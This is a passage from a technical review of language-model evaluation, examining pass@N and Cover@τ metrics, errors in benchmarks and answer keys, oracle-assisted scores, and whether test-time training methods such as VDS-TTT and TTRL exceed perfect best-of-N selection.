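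In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. A single sample is right about 34% of the time, but only ten questions had no correct sample, so a perfect verifier would score about 95%. Blind guessing with 64 tries would score almost exactly 100%. The model scores lower because on some questions it keeps giving the same wrong letters. At this pool size, a higher score may only mean that a model's answers are more varied.

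### Requiring more than one success

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) found the same effect on a set of probability problems whose test questions have only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 samples per question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@N of 1. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions whose solve rate is at least τ. Raising τ shifts the metric from breadth, how many questions the model solves at least occasionally, to depth, how many it solves reliably.

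In the ten-question example from the first section, Cover@τ is 0.9 for thresholds up to 0.05, 0.7 up to 0.3, 0.4 up to 0.9, and zero above that. The area under this curve is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.46, which is pass@1. Dragoi and colleagues prove that the area always equals pass@1, and that pass@N is a weighted average of the same curve:

pass@N = ∫₀¹ N(1 − τ)^(N−1) × Cover@τ dτ

This holds because 1 − (1 − p)^N is the integral of N(1 − τ)^(N−1) from 0 to p. Thresholds between a and b have a total weight of (1 − a)^N − (1 − b)^N. At N = 4, thresholds up to 0.05 have 19% of the weight, those from 0.05 to 0.3 have 57%, and the rest have 24%, which again gives 0.665. At N = 16, thresholds up to 0.05 have 56% of the weight and those above 0.3 have 0.3%. Pass@16 is therefore nearly the same whether the model solves a question 30% or 90% of the time.

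The right threshold depends on how the model will be used. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half the questions and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With four samples and an exact check, A solves 94% of the questions and B still solves 50%. But Cover@0.8 is zero for A and 0.5 for B, so B is the better choice for a user who can't check answers and wants to know which kinds of question to trust it with.

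The threshold also has to be above the chance rate. A blind guesser on four-choice questions has a solve rate of 0.25, so it scores 100% on Cover@0.2 and 0% on Cover@0.3. On five tasks from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems where guessing is harder, the untrained Qwen model averaged 14.94% on Cover@0.2 and 1.10% on Cover@0.8.

### Errors in tests and answer keys

The ground truth in an experiment is usually a test suite or an answer key, and both contain mistakes. False positives in the ground truth raise the reported score, whereas those in a practical verifier lower the accuracy of what the user receives. The increase in the score grows with N. If the ground truth accepts wrong answers with probability f, a question the model can never solve still counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.02, that is 28% for 16 samples and 99% for 256.

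*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) checks software repairs against formal specifications instead of tests. It provides a specification of the required behaviour for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a machine-checked proof that a reference repair meets it. About a quarter of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were wrong on some input. The model's repairs passed the tests on 85.0% of tasks, so if that error rate applies throughout, it correctly solved about 64%. The estimate depends on the specifications, and no proof can establish that a formal specification captures the behaviour requested in a vaguely worded bug report.

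Better tests give a similar figure. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that adds tests for code the original suite never reached, then generates plausible but wrong repairs and writes tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had previously passed, or about 20%. Added tests can also reject correct repairs. *SWE-ABS* reports 53 tasks in which an added test depended on some peculiarity of the reference repair; those tests were revised or removed before the main evaluation. The rejected repairs came from leaderboard submissions, which normally contain one repair per task. With 250 attempts per task, as in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a faulty repair has far more chances to pass.

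Errors in the answer key can raise or lower the score. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines RuleArena Tax, whose reference answers come from a program that calculates tax. The program omitted a rule that one line of the calculation can't fall below zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers. A model that applies the rule correctly loses credit on those questions. But a large, varied pool of samples may happen to include the mistaken answer, and the question then counts as solved.

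In the largest audit, benchmark errors lowered ordinary accuracy on net. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The experts kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. After the corrections, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. Many corrections clarified the question as well as the answer key, so not all of the gain comes from fixing wrong keys.

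Agreement between models can help locate such errors. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend each key, re-examined every objection. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models missed the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. An objection to the key survived review on 59 of these. The auditor is itself a language model and may share some of the tested models' mistakes, and no clinician had yet confirmed the result.

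A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) covers 146 olympiad-style problems with a definite final answer. The models answered 117 correctly, but human graders judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those cases. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. This doesn't matter to a user who needs only the final answer, but it does when someone treats coverage as a measure of what a model can work out. It also matters in the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds.

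### Choosing and scoring on the same samples

Some oracles choose among models or settings instead of answers. This introduces a further error, because a model that got a question right once may fail on the next attempt, whereas a correct answer stays correct. Suppose five identical models each answer a question once, with a solve rate of 0.3, and an oracle counts the question as solved if any of them gets it right. The apparent accuracy is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, which is the models' pass@5. Any system that sends the question to one of the five models will be right 30% of the time.

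Bahuguna measured this error for an oracle that picks, for each GPQA-Diamond question, the majority-vote size from 1 to 64 with the highest accuracy. The oracle raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% with a single sample to 48.6%, and Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 44.0%. But it used the same samples to choose each size and to score it. With pools of 32 samples, this overstated the result by 4.3 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama. Bahuguna now puts the real headroom at 10 to 12 points for Qwen instead of 14, and at 11 to 14 for Llama instead of 17.

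A check that Bahuguna planned in advance gave smaller figures, 2.2 and 2.6 points, because it left out votes that use the whole pool. Those votes are the noisiest option because each pool has only one, and its measured accuracy on a question is either 0 or 1.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested whether noise could explain an apparent difference between models. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy answered each of 240 test problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if at least two of the 16 answers were correct (Cover@0.10). An oracle that chose the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 points more than the best single copy.

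To measure how large a gap luck alone would produce, the researchers randomly split each problem's 80 right-or-wrong results into five groups of 16 and repeated the comparison. The groups no longer corresponded to different copies, yet the average gap was still 9.6 points. When the researchers chose a copy using eight of its answers and scored it on the other eight, the gap was 2.0 points. They also trained several routers to choose a copy based on the problem itself, and none produced a gain clearly above zero.

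In simulations, these tests missed a true gap of about five points half the time. They did detect specialisation after heavier training on two different datasets, where the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after reshuffling. Even then, the routers showed gains only at high thresholds such as 0.70, and that evidence is exploratory.

### Reporting oracle-assisted scores as results

The perfect verifier's score also misleads when researchers present it as the accuracy of a method people could use. The best-known case is self-correction, in which a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that two prominent methods used the correct label to decide when to stop. The process ended once an answer was right, so the model could never replace it with a wrong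 one.

Huang and colleagues ran the procedure for up to two rounds, with and without the labels. One task, CommonSenseQA, consists of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and task | First answer | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
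| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Self-correction raised accuracy in every case when it used labels and lowered it when it didn't. The first version of the paper also included a guessing baseline for CommonSenseQA, which kept the labels but replaced each correction with a random guess among the options not yet ruled out. A guess in round k succeeds with probability 1/(5 − k), so the round raises accuracy from x to x + (1 − x)/(5 − k). Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, guessing reaches about 82% accuracy after one round, 87.9% after two and 100% after four. Starting from GPT-4's, it reaches 91.0% after two rounds, which is better than the model's own corrections. Two rounds of correction with labels are in effect best-of-3 with a perfect verifier, except that later samples can draw on earlier ones, so the fair comparison is with pass@3.

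*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives newer results for models that are told when they are wrong. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 20% to 63% on GPQA but only from 7% to 12% on AIME. Much of the GPQA gain may come from elimination, because GPQA has four choices and guessing among the remaining options would raise 20% to 47% after one round and 73% after two. Elimination can't explain all the gains, though, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 16% to 32% on AIME.

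Later results on self-correction without labels are mixed. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concludes that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available or after large-scale fine-tuning. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that, pooled across models, correction without labels improved on the first answer on every benchmark, though stronger models gained less. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most such effects, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, to the answer's format, which determines whether the scoring program can read it before and after revision.

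Researchers can avoid the confusion by reporting scores both with a perfect verifier and with the model checking its own answers. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) reports both for its method. The averages over nine benchmarks were 76.94% and 69.87% for GPT-3.5, 75.85% and 68.05% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 71.42% and 64.84% for Gemma 2 9B. Access to the labels added about seven points that a user would not get.

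### Faults that lower the benchmark

Lucky guesses and weak tests make the frozen model's score too high, so a trained system that beats it has exceeded a higher score than it needed to. Faults that make the score too low are a more serious problem for this comparison, because a trained system can beat the frozen model by fixing them.

Answer extraction is a common source of grading errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a human inspection of the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded in HELM, a public evaluation suite. About 30 were invalid, 93.3% of them because of the grading and 3.3% because of wrong answer keys. Software tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 119 of 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had publicly reported problems. A revised version changed 102 of them, 75 because the tests required details, such as an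 exact string or ordering, that the task never specified. A model may fail such a test on every sample, even when its repairs are correct.

A limit on output length can have the same effect. When Bahuguna ran the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), the model never reached a final answer. With 8,192 tokens, it reached one in 59% of samples. The probe covered only eight questions at each limit, but a pass@N of zero at the lower limit would clearly have reflected the limit rather than the model's ability.

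Suppose a limit cuts off half the samples in the ten-question example at random. Each question's solve rate halves, so pass@4 falls from 0.665 to 0.526 and pass@16 from 0.811 to 0.744. A trained system that scores 0.60 would then appear to beat the perfect verifier at N = 4. Extra samples recover some of the loss here because the cuts are random. Real limits mostly cut off samples on the questions that need the longest reasoning, where further samples are likely to be cut off too. Bahuguna recommends reporting every accuracy figure with the share of samples that reach an answer.

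The prompt given to the frozen model matters just as much. Huang and colleagues re-examined a task in which a model must write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. In the original experiment, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44.0% to 67.0%. But the first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, while the feedback step had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts in a single attempt, and self-correction then reduced this to 75.1%.

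## Which trained systems have passed the benchmark?

Moradi and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model passed the perfect verifier on GSM8K after several rounds of training on its own answers. They call the method VDS-TTT, short for verifier-driven sample selection for test-time training. Test-time training means updating a model's weights on the very questions it has to answer, without access to the answer key. One round has four steps:

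1. The model draws N candidate answers to each test question, with N between 2 and 16.
2. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics, scores every candidate.
3. If the best candidate scores at least 0.99, the system keeps it as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody consulted the ground truth. Otherwise it skips the question. On AIME problems the threshold is 0.9, because 0.99 would exclude nearly all of them.
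4. The system fine-tunes the model to give the kept answers a higher probability, token by token. It adjusts only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the original weights.

The adapted model then answers every test question, including those skipped in training. A second round starts by sampling new candidates from the adapted model.

The frozen model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 73.09% on GSM8K. The table compares selection from its answers with one round of training.

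| Candidates per question | Frozen model, reward model selects | After one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.29% | 81.11% |
| 4 | 84.15% | 85.33% |
| 8 | 85.14% | 85.78% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 88.44% |

Moradi and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same model. Accuracy rose from 81.11% after the first round to a peak of 85.40%, then levelled off with small fluctuations. Their graph shows several later rounds above the perfect verifier's first-round accuracy.

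### Which N did the trained model beat?

The text gives neither the height of the line nor the N behind it. The first-round score of 81.11% is the table's entry for two candidates, so the repeated rounds probably used N = 2 and the line is probably the frozen model's pass@2. The other numbers are consistent with this. A perfect verifier choosing between two candidates must score at least the reward model's 80.29%, and the line must be below 85.40% for the peak to exceed it. The reward model would then have recovered at least 58% of the headroom, which is plausible for pools of two.

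With 16 candidates, the reward model reached 85.90% on the frozen model, so a perfect verifier would score at least that much and probably several points more. The trained model's peak of 85.40% is below that. The peak would have passed pass@4 only if the reward model had recovered at least 90% of the headroom at N = 4, and pass@8 only if it had recovered at least 98% at N = 8. Neither is likely for such a small verifier. The results therefore support only the claim that several rounds of training beat perfect selection from two answers.

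Even that depends on how one reads the line. Moradi and colleagues describe it as the model's accuracy if an oracle verifier "is employed at the first iteration", which could mean the accuracy of a model trained for one round on perfectly selected answers rather than pass@N. But they also call it the ideal best-of-N selection at iteration zero, which favours the pass@N reading. They don't say whether the trained model answers each question once or again chooses among several candidates. If it chooses among candidates, some of its lead would come from selection after training.

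The choice of round is another weak point. The proposed rule stops training when accuracy changes by less than a small ε in two consecutive rounds. Measuring accuracy requires the answer key, so a user without labels couldn't apply the rule. Reporting the peak of a fluctuating curve also favours the trained system, for the same reason that choosing and scoring on the same samples favoured the oracles in the previous section.

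Moradi and colleagues report no error bars. They write in the paper's checklist that multiple runs fell within the same range, but they don't give the number of runs or the spread. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point. The first round's lead over plain selection at N = 2 is 0.82 points, or about 11 questions. The rise from 80.29% to 85.40% is about 67 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

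The abstract's figure of up to 32.29% relative improvement also needs correction. It matches the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's rise from 40.18% to 72.47% on GSM8K, which is a gain of 32.29 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 80%.

### Were the frozen models scored too low?

The base scores in the VDS-TTT experiments are lower than those the models' developers reported, so training may have beaten the benchmark partly by compensating for a poor prompt, a short output limit or unreadable answers. DeepSeek reported 83.9% on MATH-500 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and NVIDIA's software catalogue lists Meta's scores for the Llama models.

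| Model and test | Base score in VDS-TTT | After one round, N = 16 | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 19.20% | 36.60% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 20.8% | 37.20% | 30.6% (all of MATH) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 31.80% | 46.40% | 48.0% (all of MATH) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 40.18% | 72.47% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 73.09% | 88.44% | 77.7% |

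In the most extreme case, the DeepSeek model scored less than half as much after training as its developer had measured without it. The most likely cause is a short output limit, because this model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developer allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 77.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 52.2% with about 3,000. Moradi and colleagues don't state their limit, but their base score of 19.20% suggests that it was even lower, or that the scoring program could not read some answers.

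Selection would then teach the model to adapt to the test's length limit. A response that breaks off before its final answer is unlikely to score 0.99, so most of the kept responses are complete, and fine-tuning on them makes complete responses more frequent. This improves performance under the given limit, but raising the limit would improve it more.

The same table appears to contain a much clearer crossing than the one on the graph. If a model's average solve rate is m, its pass@N can't exceed 1 − (1 − m)^N, the value it would have if all questions were equally hard. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, the DeepSeek model's base score was 0.54%. If that is its average solve rate, its pass@8 is at most 4.24%. After one round of training with eight candidates, the model scored 5.11%, which would put it above best-of-8 selection from the base model with a perfect verifier. But DeepSeek measured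 28.9% for this model on the 2024 AIME alone, which makes 0.54% the least trustworthy baseline in the paper, and the largest crossing that the bound can establish depends on it.

For the Llama model on GSM8K, the shortfall is only 4.6 points, and Meta's prompt included eight worked examples, but the gap is still large enough to matter. If a better prompt had raised pass@2 by as much as pass@1, any pass@2 line above 80.8% would have moved past the peak of 85.40%. The line probably lies between 80.29% and 85.40%, so this affects nearly the whole range. A better prompt would usually raise pass@2 somewhat less than pass@1, so it is unclear whether the line would have passed the peak. Rescoring the frozen model with Meta's prompt would settle the question.

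### Training on majority votes

A month before VDS-TTT, Zuo and colleagues trained models on unlabelled test questions without a separate verifier. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), samples 64 answers to a question and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, uses 32 of the answers. It calculates each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 12 of the 32 answers match the label, each of them gets a weight of about +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. Training then makes the matching answers more probable and the rest less so. The updated model generates the answers for the next vote, so the labels can improve as the model does. A later section explains why training on labels that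 are often wrong can still help.

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC (an easier competition set) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. These figures estimate pass@1 by averaging over 16 sampled answers per question.

Zuo and colleagues compare the trained model with two reference lines, which they call upper bounds. The first is maj@64, the accuracy of a 64-way majority vote by the initial model. This looked like a natural limit because older self-training methods copied the vote's answers. The trained 7-billion-parameter model's average single-answer accuracy was higher than the initial maj@64 on every benchmark in the comparison. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, average single-answer accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of the initial model's 16-way vote.

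Beating maj@N is easier than beating pass@N, which is often far higher. In the ten-question example, if each harder question has a wrong answer that is more popular than the right one, a vote among 64 answers reliably gets only the four questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time. The vote's accuracy is then about 0.4, while pass@64 is 0.89. A trained model that scored 0.6 would beat the vote by about 20 points but still be 29 points below pass@64.

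Zuo and colleagues don't report the initial model's pass@64, but their training records show that it was at least 37% on AIME 2024. The first round of votes was right for that share of the problems, and a vote can't be right unless the pool contains a correct answer. The trained model's 40.2% is only three points higher, or about one problem out of 30.

For small pools, however, the published averages are enough to prove that TTRL passed the benchmark. The table again uses the ceiling 1 − (1 − m)^N, where m is the frozen model's pass@1.

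| Model and test | Frozen pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Highest possible pass@2 | Highest possible pass@3 | Highest possible pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 24.1% | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 54.7% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
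| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% | 73.6% | 86.4% | 93.0% |

All four Qwen results exceed the ceiling on what a perfect verifier could score with two samples from the frozen model, and two also exceed the ceiling for three samples. The true pass@N values are lower than these ceilings, so the trained models may also have beaten perfect selection from somewhat larger pools. The AIME result at N = 3 is the least certain, because the frozen model's score comes from only 480 answers. The averages are not enough to tell whether the Llama model passed the benchmark.

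The second reference line is reinforcement learning on the same test questions with their true labels, which Zuo and colleagues call "RL (leakage)". With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, TTRL's accuracy curve came close to this line. The comparison measures how much accuracy the model loses by learning from votes instead of the answer key. The line is an empirical reference for one training algorithm, not a proven bound. It doesn't replace pass@N, because RL (leakage) uses the labels to change the model, while a perfect verifier uses them to choose among fixed answers.

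### How much of the gain is repair?

The frozen models in the TTRL experiments also had faults that training could remove. Zuo and colleagues limited most models to 3,072 tokens per answer and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. On the easiest level, the frozen model wrote 2,339 tokens on average and was right 25.9% of the time. After training, it wrote 624 tokens and was right 71.2% of the time. On the hardest level, length fell from 1,751 to 985 tokens and accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. The frozen model wrote its longest answers to the easiest problems, yet its accuracy on them was barely higher than on the hardest, so it was probably writing past its answer or hitting the token limit. Much of the improvement on easy problems therefore seems to come from learning to stop once the problem is answered.

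The measured gain also depends on how answers are drawn from the model. In the main results, which use random sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the frozen and trained models both scored 20.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about the same amount under both methods, rising from 16.7% to 43.3% with greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain its improvement.

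Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, turned this effect into an evaluation method. They argue that a base model can score badly because it is unfamiliar with a type of task, even when it has the ability to do it. Their procedure first trains a model on one labelled example to teach it the expected format, then applies TTRL to the benchmark questions. Before the procedure, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. After every model went through it, the lead nearly disappeared, except that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on the stronger model's outputs, stayed ahead.

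Wang and Heckel also trained on a random half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both, so the models were not just memorising answers to the questions they had trained on. This result fits the familiarity explanation, but it also fits a general improvement in mathematics. Testing a frozen model with a good prompt and enough room to answer would help distinguish the two. If familiarity is the main cause, the model's pass@N should rise and most of the crossings in the table should vanish.

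Moradi and colleagues also compare VDS-TTT and TTRL directly, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report average accuracies of 38.3% for VDS-TTT and 32.5% for TTRL over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, but the three VDS-TTT scores (10.0%, 38.5% and 54.2%) average 34.2%. Much of the remaining lead comes from AIME, where they report 3.3% for TTRL, a difference of two problems. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL scores 10.0% on AIME with the same model and averages 35.3% over the three tests, so the ranking of the two methods is unsettled.

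### Results from 2026

A later paper, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), makes the missing comparison possible because it reports pass@16 for the frozen model. It tests TTRL and a new variant, TTRL-CoCoV, on two Qwen3 base models. TTRL-CoCoV has the model check the leading answers itself when the votes on a question show low agreement, and training skips the question if none passes. When agreement is high, correct answers of unusual length earn a small bonus, to keep the model from settling into one short template. A third run used GRPO with the true labels. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

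| Test | Frozen pass@1 | TTRL pass@1 | TTRL-CoCoV pass@1 | True labels pass@1 | Frozen pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 35.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.8% | 3.3% | 18.2% | 22.5% | 31.6% |
| MATH-500 | 67.5% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 90.2% |
| Average of six tests | 31.3% | 32.7% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 63.3% |

No trained model's pass@1 reached the frozen model's pass@16 on any of the six tests, at either 4 or 8 billion parameters, even after training with true labels. Some did exceed the frozen model's limits at smaller N. The frozen 4-billion-parameter model's pass@2 is at most 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 15.0% on AIME 2025. TTRL-CoCoV's pass@1 exceeded both limits without labels, though by less than half a percentage point on AIME 2024. Training with true labels also produced a pass@1 of 22.5% on AIME 2025, above the upper limit of 21.6% on the frozen model's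 pass@3.

In the original TTRL experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial pass@64 on AIME 2024 may well have been higher than the 40.2% it reached through training. It started from a pass@1 of 12.9%, and a frozen model with a pass@1 of 10.4% covered 35.5% of the problems with just 16 samples. This is only a rough estimate because the models differ.

Plain TTRL helped Qwen3-4B much less than it helped the earlier Qwen models, and it more than halved accuracy on AIME 2025. Results were also mixed in other reruns. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found substantial gains only where the model was already suited to the task, such as Qwen on mathematics, and marginal gains or none elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), which used Qwen3.5-9B on tasks such as recognising intentions and humour, TTRL helped in some settings but not in others. Certain models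 have thus repeatedly passed the benchmark at small N on mathematics, but there is little reason to expect this where the majority vote is unreliable.

### A successor model at the programming olympiad

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics involve a much larger pool. The contest has six programming problems, each divided into subtasks, worth 600 points in total. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask across all submissions, so the contest's grader acts as a perfect verifier for whatever a system submits. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming.

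*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi would have scored 156 points on average by submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem. It scored 213 with the permitted 50 submissions by using a selection method that grouped programs by their outputs on generated test inputs and ranked the groups. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection method closed 28% of the gap between the scores for 50 random submissions and 10,000 submissions.

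A checkpoint of the successor model o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions, beating o1-ioi's score with 10,000. For each problem, it drew 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The grader still picked the best of those 50, so both scores rely on a perfect verifier, and the comparison doesn't show that one answer from o3 beats 10,000 from o1-ioi.

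The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is also less controlled than the VDS-TTT and TTRL experiments, in which the trained model began as an exact copy of the frozen one. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning and, for this checkpoint, more recent training data. The paper does not establish that the two models started from the same pretrained weights. Their prompts also differed, since o1-ioi saw each subtask separately and o3 saw the whole problem. The olympiad took place after the checkpoint's training data ended, and OpenAI searched that data for the test problems, so leaked solutions probably don't explain the 33.5-point lead. But any of the other differences could have produced it, and six problems from one contest are a small sample.

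The Decoder reported that OpenAI again achieved a gold-level score with 50 submissions, this time at the 2025 olympiad itself and with an ensemble of general-purpose models. An ensemble is even harder to compare with a single frozen generator. The small experiments on mathematics are better evidence of whether training can beat perfect selection from the same starting model, even though their pools are thousands of times smaller.

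## How can training exceed a limit on selection?

The bound on selection applies only to a frozen generator, so a retrained model can exceed the old pass@N without violating it. How far the model can exceed that score depends on what it can learn from its own samples.

### How repeated selection compounds

Suppose one round of training teaches the model to give each answer, in a single attempt, with the same probability as best-of-N with a perfect verifier. Chow and colleagues give these probabilities for right-or-wrong scoring. Selection multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by (1 − p)^(N − 1) and the probability of each correct answer by [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p. The model's new solve rate, which is the total probability of all correct answers, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

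A second round starts from this higher rate. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that best-of-N applied to a best-of-N distribution is the same as best-of-N² applied to the original model. After t rounds,

solve rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(N^t)

The table follows a question with p = 0.05 through three rounds of four samples.

| Rounds | Samples drawn | Trained model, one answer | Frozen model, perfect verifier, same samples |
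|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.560 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.962 | 0.460 |

The frozen model would need 64 samples to reach an accuracy of 0.962. The system can reach the same accuracy with 12 samples, including those used for the final answer, if it trains for two rounds and gives its third pool to a perfect verifier.

BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, turns this identity into a training method that aims to give users best-of-N quality from a single sample. The repeated version fixes N at 2 and distils from a recent copy of the model each time, so ten ideal rounds would correspond to best-of-1,024. Small pools also make training less sensitive to errors in the estimated ranking of answers. Sessa and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models, with reward models as the verifiers, so their results don't test the formula for right-or-wrong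 answers. *Faster WIND* (2024) later analysed the repeated version as a game between models and proposed faster algorithms for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round makes the model only as good as best-of-N from the original, so exceeding that limit requires repeated rounds. VDS-TTT also exceeded the benchmark only in later rounds.

The idea is older than language models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play the board game Hex using a method called expert iteration. A slow tree search, the expert, looks for good moves in many positions. The network, the apprentice, learns to predict those moves and then guides the next search. The difference in playing strength between the expert and the apprentice limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round.

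In preliminary tests, a network trained to imitate the search won 87 of 162 games against it. When the network's suggestions guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. With twice the computation, the plain search won only 56% of games against the original version. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used the same loop, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes its tree search as the step that improves on the network's own moves. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the approach to language models.

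### The limit for a single question

The compounding formula assumes that the model learns the whole best-of-N distribution, but four samples aren't enough to determine that distribution. With p = 0.05, they include a correct answer 18.5% of the time, and training on it could at best raise the solve rate to 1. The other 81.5% of the time, all four are wrong, and if the model learns nothing from wrong answers, its solve rate stays at 0.05. The average solve rate after one round is therefore at most 0.185 + 0.815 × 0.05 = 0.226. This equals the frozen model's pass@5, and the trained system also uses five samples, four for training and one for its answer.

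The same holds for any number of rounds if the system gets no help from other questions, its only feedback is whether a finished answer is right, wrong answers don't change the model, and the prompt for each attempt contains only the question.

Under these conditions, the generator stays the same until its first success. Suppose the trained system and the frozen model use the same random draws. If the frozen model's n samples are all wrong, the trained system has drawn the same n wrong answers and has nothing correct to return. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the total number of samples, including the final answer. A perfect verifier choosing among n samples from the frozen model achieves exactly this accuracy.

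At an equal budget, a trained system can therefore exceed the limit only by transferring what it learns between questions, learning from failures, using graded or stepwise feedback, or building on earlier attempts. A system that trains on one problem at a time, such as TTT-Discover, can't use transfer, so it needs at least one of the other three. Training on a wrong pseudo-label also changes the model before its first success, so methods with practical verifiers can fall outside the limit too, and the change may improve or worsen their results.

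Practitioners run into this limit when every attempt fails. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, a group of identical rewards has no effect on the model. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a run where the task was far beyond the base model's ability and the reward stayed at zero for 156 training steps.

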